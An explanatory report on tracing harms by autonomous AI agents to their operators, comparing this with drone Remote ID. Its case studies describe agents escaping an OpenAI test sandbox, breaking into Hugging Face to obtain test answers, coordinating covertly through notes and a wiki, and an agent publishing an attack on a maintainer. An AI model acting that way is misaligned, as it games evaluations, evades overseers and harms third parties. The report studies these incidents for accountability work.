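# Attributing harms from autonomous AI agents when the responsible operator is unknown

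## What tracing an AI agent to its operator involves

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools such as a web browser, a code shell or a messaging account. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and controls its goals, tools and accounts. When an agent causes harm, the people affected can usually see what it did but often cannot tell who operates it. Attribution means linking the observed action to the operator, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators have attributed computer intrusions for decades, and most of the difficulties they face also apply to agents. In agent cases, the company that runs the model is a new source of evidence.

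*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to someone else's service. That service might belong to a small firm that sells bicycle parts from a single server. One night the server would stop answering customers because an unidentified program was requesting prices hundreds of times a second.

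The parts firm is the victim. The operator is a retailer that wanted to follow its competitors' prices and forgot to limit how often the agent could retry. The agent's software runs on a machine rented from a hosting provider. The model usually runs elsewhere, on machines belonging to a model vendor, a company that sells access to a model through accounts. The agent sends the vendor what it has read, and the vendor's machines send back the next step to take. The vendor logs each connected run of calls as a model session under the retailer's account. If the agent had worked through an account on a marketplace or a social network, that service would be the platform. Some operators run the model on machines they control. An agent run this way is self-hosted, and no vendor has a log of it.

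### From the harm to a person

To trace the flooding of the server to someone a court could summon, an investigator has to link six things in order: the harmful action, a network address or platform account, the running agent, the model session, the vendor account, and a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation with legal standing. Different parties hold the evidence for each link.

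| Link | Evidence that makes it | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action to address or platform account | Server or platform logs | Victim or platform |
| Address or platform account to running agent | Subscriber and rental records, then files on the machine | Internet or hosting provider, platform, operator |
| Running agent to model session | A match between what the agent read or did outside and what passed through the model | Victim has one half, vendor the other; the operator may have both |
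| Model session to vendor account | Account-linked logs | Vendor |
| Vendor account to legal person | Sign-up, payment and identity records | Vendor and payment companies |

The parts firm's own log contains the source address, which is probably genuine in this case. Internet packets carry a source address but no name. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) opposed calls to rebuild the internet so that packets could be traced to people, partly because the existing addresses are more useful than critics suppose. They cite a 2009 experiment in which nearly a third of internet customers could forge a source address undetected. But replies go to the source address, so forgery is useful only for one-way floods of traffic. An agent reading prices needs those replies. The address in the log may still belong to an intermediary.

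The next steps are long-established police work, which Lin (2016) describes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. Investigators look up which internet provider holds the address, then subpoena the provider to find out who was using the address at the time. The provider may have already deleted the record, or it may share one address among many customers. Even a clear answer can mislead investigators. In Lin's scenario, the trail from an attacked military computer in San Francisco leads to the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, but a man in Greece has taken it over.

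Linking the running agent to a model session is the difficult step, and it has no real counterpart in Lin's account. The victim sees the agent's requests but not the model calls that produced them. The vendor sees the model's inputs and outputs and the account they belong to, but not what the agent then does in the world. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. A complaint that "something hit our server on Tuesday night" gives a vendor little to search for among all the sessions running at the time, and the victim may not know which vendor to complain to. Even detailed logs on the victim's side may not identify the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had more than 17,000 recorded events from an agent's intrusion in July 2026 but, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), still did not know which model had driven it. One proposed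 way to make the link is a canary, distinctive content that somebody places where the agent will read it, so that the vendor has something specific to search for.

The operator's own machine may hold evidence of both the agent's outside actions and the vendor account behind them. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a test computer and compared disk images before and after each task. They found most of what they wanted in a single hidden folder, including full conversation transcripts, a history of tool use and the credentials for the model vendor. An investigator with that folder could connect the outside actions to the vendor account in an afternoon. But the investigator must already know whose machine to seize, so the folder is more useful for confirming a suspect than for finding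 one.

Ordinary AI forensics also stops helping at this point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by what the investigator can reach. The model's owner can examine its internals, the firm that deployed it has prompts, logs and records of tool use, and an outsider can see only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. An outsider who needs more must rely on the provider's cooperation, for which they find no standard procedure. Their running example is a financial firm whose own assistant goes wrong, so the deploying firm is known and can supply its logs. When the operator is unknown, investigators have nobody to ask for the prompts and tool records.

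The last step, linking an account to the person behind it, can fail without obvious signs. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that banks must check who their customers are, while some other online services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous user. If a vendor account is in an invented name, investigators can trace an agent to it and still not know whom to sue.

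Suppose investigators already have an address from the victim's log, and assume for illustration that each of the four remaining links holds 80% of the time, given that the one before it held. The whole chain then holds in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For the whole chain to hold 80% of the time, each of the four links would have to hold about 95% of the time.

Real links will be unequal, and this affects where effort should go. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the vendor's log always ties a session to an account, that investigators can match an agent to its session 10% of the time, and that the other two links stay at 80%. The overall success rate falls to about 6%. Perfect identity checks at sign-up would raise it to 8%, while matching agents to sessions 80% of the time would raise it to 51%.

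Investigators can shorten the chain if the hosting provider knows who rented the machine, because they can then go from the address to the retailer without contacting a model vendor. With a self-hosted agent, some route of this kind is all they have. Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods (platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails, legal process) are sufficient for individual incidents. But they point out that every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can work through them. That seems right, and it means that when a bicycle-parts firm loses one night's sales, nobody may trace the agent responsible even if it is possible to do so.

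### Four questions that people merge

Clark and Landau argue that attribution is several problems, and that different purposes need different answers. A defender trying to stop a flood of traffic needs the addresses of the attacking machines immediately and can tolerate a few mistakes, while a prosecutor needs to identify a person and can wait. For agents, it helps to separate four questions: whether an agent was involved at all, which agent it was, who ran it, and who is legally responsible.

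Detecting whether an agent was involved is becoming possible, at least for web traffic. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to sites set up to record network details, request headers and browser characteristics. They could tell all six from humans and from one another, and the agents' stealth features often made them easier to detect. IP addresses alone were unreliable because bots change them easily. The human baseline came from the researchers' own computers, so the study does not show how often the same tests would flag an ordinary customer with an unusual browser.

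Conversely, a human may be behind what looks like an agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looks for such cases on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there wake on a regular schedule, and a human who prompts one disrupts it, so an account with evenly timed posts is probably running by itself. That doesn't make the agent fully independent, though. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses that human-written configuration files set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent can therefore post on schedule while spreading spam on its owner's instructions.

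Identifying what sort of agent caused a harm is easier than identifying who operates it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that hand over tempting credentials only after the visitor has done something revealing, such as writing a change record in its own words. From those traces they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, they picked the right harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, out of four 92% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still revealed useful evidence in how they wrote. The method is meant to identify what is attacking rather than who, and it cannot single out an operator because many customers run the same model in the same harness. It could still help the victim work out which vendor to approach, though it would help less with an open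 model that many companies host.

Identifying an agent can also mean identifying which running copy acted, which is harder. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for one copy working for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the wifi, consults models from other companies, and ends up using a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents involved no longer exist. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an act to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out agents as lasting units with coherent goals of their own. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law will need both. Finding an operator requires only thin identity, but that still means telling agents apart well enough to avoid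 blaming one person for another person's agent.

Identifying the operator does not settle who should pay for the harm or on what legal theory. Lin distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person who launched it, and the party ultimately responsible for it, who may be an employer, a client or a government. Arbel and colleagues say that the law may or may not end up holding a human liable, but where it should, someone must first identify the person in charge.

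### Careless, malicious, hijacked

The retailer in the example is a careless operator that wanted prices and accidentally caused an outage. Chocron and colleagues describe another careless operator, whose customer-retention agent learns that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates into harassment. Careless operators have usually not tried to hide, so the rental record is in their own name and the vendor account is the one they use for everything else. A warning may be enough to make them stop.

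If the retailer wanted the parts firm offline, the requests could be identical. But a malicious operator will try to break every link in the table, using other people's computers as relays, stolen logins, false account details, or a filter that rewrites whatever the agent reads before it reaches the vendor. The surest way to stay out of the vendor's log is to self-host the model. Serious attackers do not always do this, because the strongest hosted models are convenient and good at the job. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

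In the remaining cases, the operator did not want the harmful act and may not have been careless. A third party can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which people steered agents into acting against their owners' interests, including through denial-of-service attacks and the destruction of files. An agent can also depart from its task with no outsider involved. OpenAI (2026) found that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test to get the answers. When an agent has been hijacked, tracing it successfully leads to an operator who is partly a victim. Finding the hijacker takes a second investigation, which starts from the planted text and may not lead to a vendor account.

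The victim can seldom tell these cases apart, because a flood looks the same in each. Gruber and Hilgert take the central forensic question to be how what the agent did differs from what its user requested, knew or intended. The evidence that separates the cases is in the operator's instructions, configuration and transcripts, so investigators often learn which kind of case they have only after they find the operator. A tracing method that works only on careless operators is still useful, but nobody can know in advance whether it will work in a given case.

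### Why compare agents with drones

Small drones raise the same problem, because people on the ground can see the machine but its controller is somewhere else. The United States and other places already have an identification rule, Remote ID, which requires a drone in flight to broadcast an identifier, its position, and the position of its control station or take-off point. Proposals for agents use similar ideas; Chan and colleagues compare tying an agent to a person with number plates and vehicle registries. Drones therefore provide a record, which agents do not yet have, of how such a rule works with operators who comply, operators who forget and operators who would rather stay unknown. The comparison is imperfect. Unlike a drone, which is one object in one place, agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge and vanish, as Arbel and colleagues note. But an agent running on a rented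 model leaves a running record with a company that can be located and contacted, while a home-built drone may leave no such record.

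## How the operators were found in two incidents of 2026

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work. In July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The victims could study in detail what the agents had done but could not name the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator eventually confessed anonymously. The operator in the Hugging Face case was OpenAI, which learned this only when its own investigation overlapped with Hugging Face's. No agent identifier, court order or victim's request to a model vendor revealed either operator. Both cases are well known partly because they were solved, so they don't show how often such cases are solved.

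### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. After Shambaugh rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's reputation. Shambaugh (2026) recorded the search for the agent's operator in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

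Shambaugh knew which account was involved because the code change, the comments and the post all came through GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, under the username crabby-rathbun. The username did not identify the operator. GitHub may hold sign-up details and network addresses for the account, but the public cannot see them. The agent's comments did not help either. In one, it mentioned guidance from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh put little weight on any of it.

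The remaining evidence was the timing of the agent's public activity. Shambaugh asked for forensic tools, and Robert Lehmann replied with a spreadsheet that showed how to chart that activity over time. Shambaugh built a fuller data set the same way and found that the agent had worked for 59 hours straight, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

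Hardly anyone stays at a keyboard for 59 hours, so the block is good evidence that software was doing the work, as Shambaugh concluded. It is much weaker evidence that nobody told the software to attack, because typing an instruction takes only a few seconds. The schedule test from *The Moltbook Illusion* would be hard to apply here, because much of MJ Rathbun's activity was a response to other people's comments. Shambaugh had the same problem when plotting the activity by time of day. The agent's hours mostly reflected when American GitHub users were awake, so they were less useful for guessing the operator's time zone than a human intruder's working hours can be.

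Shambaugh then asked everyone running an agent on OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun used, to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs. Anyone could have claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked claimants to send a unique key in a message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which only someone in control of those accounts could do. Claimants could stay anonymous. The test is easy to run and hard to fake, and it would be worth copying in other cases. But it only proves that the claimant controls the account at the time of the test. It doesn't reveal the claimant's name or who was giving the agent instructions on the night of the attack.

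Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement on the agent's own blog. Posting there demonstrated the kind of control that Shambaugh had asked claimants to prove. The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to deal with the comment and not ask. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. In the statement, the operator did not explain why the agent then kept running for most of a week.

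The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. Both measures are good security practice, but together they also remove most of the clues that would lead from an agent to its operator. Even an operator who isn't trying to hide may therefore be hard to trace.

The operator also switched among several models from several vendors, so no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. This makes it hard for any vendor to notice misconduct or reconstruct it afterwards. Investigators can still trace the operator if just one vendor matches one model session to an account. If a hosted model drafted the 1,100-word attack, its vendor could search for the text, provided it had kept the session. However, the victim has more companies to approach when the operator uses several vendors.

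With the statement in hand, Shambaugh gave odds on how the attack came about:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction, review or approval;
- 20% that the operator directed it, or saw it happening and approved;
- 5% that a human wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat session, and pretended to be an agent.

The evidence that the agent acted autonomously is mainly its speed and style. It researched Shambaugh and published posts of about a thousand words back to back, with obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have done by hand. The operator's statement rambled, had spelling mistakes, and used curly apostrophes, as if pasted from a word processor, while the agent's posts used straight ones. The agent also published an apology and attacked nobody else, which does not fit well with a human troll. The evidence against autonomy is that the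 operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, waited six days to come forward, and gave an apology that Shambaugh found half-hearted. The small probability given to a human impostor reflects the novelty of the attack and a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Shambaugh divides the 75% between two possibilities, without estimating how likely each is. An OpenClaw agent reads a personality file at the start of each session, and this agent's file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The operator may have written a combative file and paid little attention to the result, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it, as OpenClaw's default instructions allow. The operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared.

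Almost all the evidence on this point comes from the operator. The agent and the operator each published a copy of the personality file, and the copies match except for a few missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the blog where both copies appeared, so the match adds little evidence. Shambaugh acknowledges that the whole account could be invented. The transcripts OpenClaw keeps on the operator's machine could probably have settled the question, but Shambaugh had only the activity on GitHub.

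The account was never traced to a legal person. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went quiet. Shambaugh therefore got an explanation and an end to the activity, which may be what most victims want from a careless operator, but a victim who wanted compensation would still have had nobody to sue.

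### The Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion started during a test at OpenAI, which was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some of them got out and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass the test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in an independent investigation, estimated that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

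OpenAI was both the operator and the model vendor, so the later links in the chain, from model session to account to legal person, all lay within one company. That should have made this an easy case, but no one connected the intrusion to OpenAI until a week after it ended. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
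|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of the production systems | Nobody has noticed that OpenAI's agents are responsible |
| 16 | The company discloses the intrusion and does not know which model was behind it | — |
| 17 | OpenAI gets in touch | Staff ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | — | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems; nothing suggests a connection |
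| 20 | Staff tell OpenAI that they have already replaced two of the credentials it found | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files, report them, and make the connection |
| 21 | — | The company publicly discloses its models' role |

In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered whether the model was a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open-weight model without restrictions. It did not list an AI company's own test as a possibility. Hugging Face had already brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI asked whether the unknown attacker had accessed OpenAI's data.

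The alert of 19 July concerned different targets. The monitoring tool raised it because agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company probably would not have started looking when it did.

Three findings connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. OpenAI's staff had preserved files from an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing data and tools. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials and the old ones would stop working, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of an OpenAI package server,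 a machine that supplies software to the agents' test environment.

These three clues differ in strength. The agents had found many of their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI treats the overlap as making a common cause possible. The outside account is distinctive, but it belonged to an innocent user whose credential had leaked, so anyone who traced the intrusion only that far would have identified the wrong person. The hostname is the strongest clue because it belonged to a machine that OpenAI ran. Even so, a company's hostname in an attacker's traffic can mean that the company is the attacker, that it is another victim, or that someone wants to frame it, an ambiguity that OpenAI's files resolved.

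The usual first step, tracing the harmful action to a network address, would have misled investigators here. Besides the Organization 1 account, the agents had taken over and worked through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so an investigator following addresses back from Hugging Face would have found other victims. The investigations were instead connected through credentials, distinctive strings that each side had on file. These worked much like a canary, although nobody had planted them for that purpose.

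Finding the operator depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He highlighted the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. A careless operator with a competent security team will make contact in this way. A malicious operator would find the same credentials in its files and keep quiet, and a small business running one agent probably wouldn't have anyone examining the files.

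OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In May, agents that were supposed to be working separately began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May an internal team had seen an agent taking part, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a particular evaluation, a step at which most outside investigators fail, and then advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, they discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the package server. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

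OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of the notes between agents. Many workloads also shared a single credential for the package server, so the credential alone could not be used to tell which agent had done what. For attribution, the larger failure was that OpenAI paid too little attention to what it already knew. It had the records and had linked the activity to its own agents in June, but those findings did not lead it to the outside harm until the agents had attacked its own infrastructure again.

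In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). Researchers thought the agents were looking for ways in, but neither they nor OpenAI found evidence of a breach at that stage or of a connection with the July intrusion. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the events of 13 May. The report does describe an agent using an exposed credential that day to search for a file, but it dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform to 26 May, almost two weeks later than Wiedermann-Möller's evidence suggests.

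An outsider could in principle have used public material to connect OpenAI to the intrusion. In *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Forman, Kharlov and colleagues (2026) describe how three of them learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their start-up's product in June. While following that up, they found coded fragments that had been on a public link-shortening service for more than two months. One set decoded to a program aimed at Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal package server. They eventually decoded more than 80,000 such items. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence, although it had not known about this collection of links. Already knowing whose agents they were looking for helped the searchers a great deal.

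### Agents traced by resemblance

Two other incidents from the same spring and summer began with an unknown source and ended at OpenAI. In these, outsiders did the tracing.

Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents had been sharing answers to timed research tasks. Many had chosen names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of their edits on DSEWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Each fact is weak evidence alone, because anyone can pick a username and Azure has many customers. The timing is better evidence. Visitors from addresses associated with OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents,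 which had been editing on most days for a month, abruptly stopped on 22 June. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had discovered the activity and intervened.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, the day after the study came out, that the agents were its own. Satter, reporting for Reuters, wrote that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI therefore knew it was the operator before the outside researchers published, while the public had no way of knowing. In a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models as a research question to write up in publications, but had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. It accepted that it needed standards for when to disclose such cases.

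The RubyGems case took longer. RubyGems is the public repository from which programmers download packages of code for the Ruby language. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to it, and its maintainers closed new registrations for four days. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose, since the packages were collecting public information from British local government websites. Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the campaign to OpenAI agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen listed "oai" as their author, and the work resembled the research tasks on the German wiki.

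Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary with the same title, finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing part, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. That seems right, since the letters in the names could be a prank or a false trail, while similar tasks carried out with similar tricks are harder to explain away. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the story that Claims Journal carried, that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the outside researchers had found it. If so, the outside researchers identified the operator before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the best records of what its agents did. The dates also fit poorly with OpenAI's August timeline. Kitts and colleagues date the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May, three weeks before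 the earliest outside file that the company had confirmed.

Each confirmed case has made the next one easier to find. When the wiki study appeared, Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to an AI agent to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The agent found new sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group, Swarmchasers, that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites this way. The May probing of Hugging Face was also attributed by resemblance. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, judged that it very closely matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

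The method needs a confirmed case to start from, and it suits an operator with many agents that do similar work and don't try to disguise it. An agent like MJ Rathbun, running alone for one person, offers much less to compare. The risk of false accusation also grows as researchers publish more examples. Anyone can now read how OpenAI's stray agents named themselves and what they wrote, and a malicious operator could have its own agents imitate them.

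## How drone Remote ID works and how well it has worked

Since September 2023, almost anyone who flies a registered drone in the United States has had to let it broadcast Remote ID, a signal the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a digital licence plate. Strangers with a receiver can read the signal, which can also show them where the pilot is, but as with a licence plate, they cannot look up the name it is registered under. The signal is lost unless somebody within a few miles has a receiver switched on.

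### Who must broadcast, and what

The Remote ID rule is Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA issued in January 2021. It covers people who fly drones that they have registered or should have registered, and foreign civil drones in American airspace. The main exception is for very small drones. Owners need not register a drone of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less if they fly it only for recreation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Drones* (2024). An estate agent who photographs houses with the same drone has to register it and broadcast Remote ID information. Building a drone at home does not in itself exempt the owner.

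Under the current rules in the eCFR's *Operating Requirement*, pilots can comply in three ways. The simplest is to buy a drone with the equipment built in. The drone must broadcast from take-off to shutdown, and the pilot must land as soon as practicable if the signal fails. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) also requires such a drone to test its equipment before each flight and to be unable to take off unless it is broadcasting. The maker must make the Remote ID function harder to tamper with, but the rule sets no test for tamper resistance.

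The owner of an older or home-built drone can attach a broadcast module, a small add-on transmitter with its own serial number. A module reports the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, and the pilot must keep the drone in sight. The remaining option is to fly without Remote ID equipment at an approved site, such as a model-aircraft club's field. Only recognised community organisations and educational institutions can apply for site approval, which lasts four years. Both the pilot and the drone must stay inside the site's boundary.

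Since January 2024, the European Union has required a similar broadcast from most drones that carry one of its official class marks, but not from the lightest class, under 250 grams. The message contents differ slightly.

| | US, built-in | US, add-on module | EU, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number or a session ID | Module's serial number | Drone's serial number and the operator's registration number |
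| Drone | Position, altitude, velocity | Position, altitude, velocity | Position, height, course, speed |
| Pilot | Position and altitude of the control station | Position and altitude of the take-off point | Pilot's position, or the take-off point if that is unavailable |
| Time mark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status | Yes | Not required | Yes |

The European operator number is the same for every drone a person owns, so one lookup identifies the operator. The American message gives the serial number of the aircraft or module, and a lookup works only if the owner has listed that number on the registration, as the rule requires.

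A session ID is a temporary label that a drone with built-in Remote ID could broadcast instead of its serial number, so that outsiders could not link one flight to the next. The rule allows session IDs, but in 2024 GAO still described them as an option pilots might have in the future. In practice, each drone has broadcast the same serial number on every flight.

The drone sends its message at least once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, on unlicensed radio bands that ordinary phones can receive. The reported positions of the drone and control station must be within 100 feet of their actual positions 95% of the time. The limit for the drone's altitude is 150 feet.

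The FAA's December 2019 proposal would also have required drones to send their data over the internet to service providers, which would have created a record of flights whether or not anyone nearby was listening. The agency dropped this requirement after heavy public opposition and unforeseen technical difficulties. It argued that a local broadcast is cheaper, works without an internet connection and is harder to disable everywhere at once. Those are reasonable arguments for a safety system, but the decision left investigators dependent on someone nearby having recorded the broadcast.

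### From a signal to a name

If a drone hovers over a football ground during a match, a police officer with a suitable phone app can immediately see where its control station is and walk there, usually a short distance. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports on an FAA-funded study of Remote ID signals, in which about 58% of the flight data came from drones within a tenth of a nautical mile (185 metres) of the pilot and almost 93% from drones within half a nautical mile. An officer who reaches the pilot in time can ask for a name without needing the registry.

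Police may have little time to find the pilot during a flight. Flights typically last under 35 minutes, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an earlier study by the same FAA-sponsored alliance of universities. Once the pilot has left, police have to match the serial number to a registration, which only the FAA and the officials it authorises can do.

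GAO reported that in early 2024, police sent the number to one of the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program agents, who checked the registry and replied with the owner's details, typically within 48 hours. The whole country had 25 of these agents, who also dealt with drug smuggling by air. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this process would significantly delay a response. One large city's police force had expected to search the registry directly once the rule took effect, but found that it could not.

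Many police forces had not got as far as sending a number. The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. The FAA's videos and handbook on drones for the police did not cover Remote ID. FAA officials had concentrated on getting manufacturers to comply and planned to work out what the police needed after the operators' deadline. GAO interviewed a small, non-random sample of agencies, so its findings don't show how common this lack of knowledge was nationally. However, the figures for the 48-hour reply and the number of agents came from the FAA itself rather than from these interviews.

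Police also faced a legal obstacle. Until September 2023, the FAA's privacy notice for the registry let it routinely share owners' details with them only when those details were relevant to the FAA's own enforcement. The revised notice allows sharing for any violation of law that an agency is responsible for investigating. The FAA made this change only days before pilots had to comply with the Remote ID rule, and more than two years after issuing it.

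Access has improved slowly since then. After GAO reported in June 2024, Fox News found that local police still could not get into the registry themselves. By January 2026 the FAA had built a lookup tool called DiSCVR that lets parts of the Department of Homeland Security retrieve registration and flight-authorisation data. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. At a conference in March 2026, FAA staff showed local and state police an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO had also recommended that Homeland Security plan and schedule an application of its own. The department expected to finish that work by August 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

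Faster lookups help only if someone has received the drone's signal. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers for the 2025 ASSURE study, estimates their range at about 3 nautical miles in cities and suburbs and 7 in the countryside, depending on weather, terrain and interference. At the urban range, one receiver covers about 97 square kilometres, so a city of 800 square kilometres would need at least nine, and more in practice because their coverage areas have to overlap. ASSURE found no consolidated national network of receivers and considered its absence an obstacle to holding pilots accountable. If a drone damages a roof in a town without receivers, the homeowner has no serial number to give the police, even if the drone complied with the rule.

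A successful lookup returns the drone's owner, who may have lent or sold it. The position of the control station is better evidence of who was flying, but only if somebody went there or a camera covered the spot.

### Forged broadcasts

The account so far assumes that the broadcast is true, but Part 89 does not require a drone to prove that a message is its own. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with cheap radio equipment and open-source software can transmit any message they like. In one of its examples, a smuggler flies contraband into a prison while broadcasting a made-up or copied identifier, so that guards take the drone for a legitimate one. In another, an attacker records a law-abiding pilot's signal and replays it near a stadium during a flight ban. Police would then use the serial number to link the apparent offence to a registered owner who may not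 have been there.

Copying a real drone's serial number is worse for attribution than making one up. An investigator soon discovers that a made-up number leads nowhere, whereas a copied one leads to a real person who has to explain it away. It is unclear how often anyone does this outside a laboratory, but a prosecutor who relied only on a recorded broadcast would have a weak case.

A digital signature is the standard way to authenticate a message. The sender signs the message with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. ASTM F3411, the technical specification that most manufacturers follow, includes an optional signature scheme, but receivers need an internet connection to use it.

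The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a fuller scheme between 2022 and 2024 called the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). A drone generates a private key and a matching public key. Its identifier is formatted as an internet address and combines codes for a registry with a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with a different key. The registry signs a statement that it has accepted this identifier and key. In flight, the drone broadcasts this statement along with messages signed with its private key. A receiver that already holds the registry's public key can check both without going online.

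A forger can copy the identifier but cannot sign new messages under it without the private key. Signed messages also expire, so a recording soon stops working, although an attacker who relays a message within moments may still succeed. DRIP lets a drone use a new identifier for each flight and lets the registry disclose the owner's name only to authorised inquirers. It therefore offers better evidence and more privacy than a permanent serial number, but the American rule does not require it.

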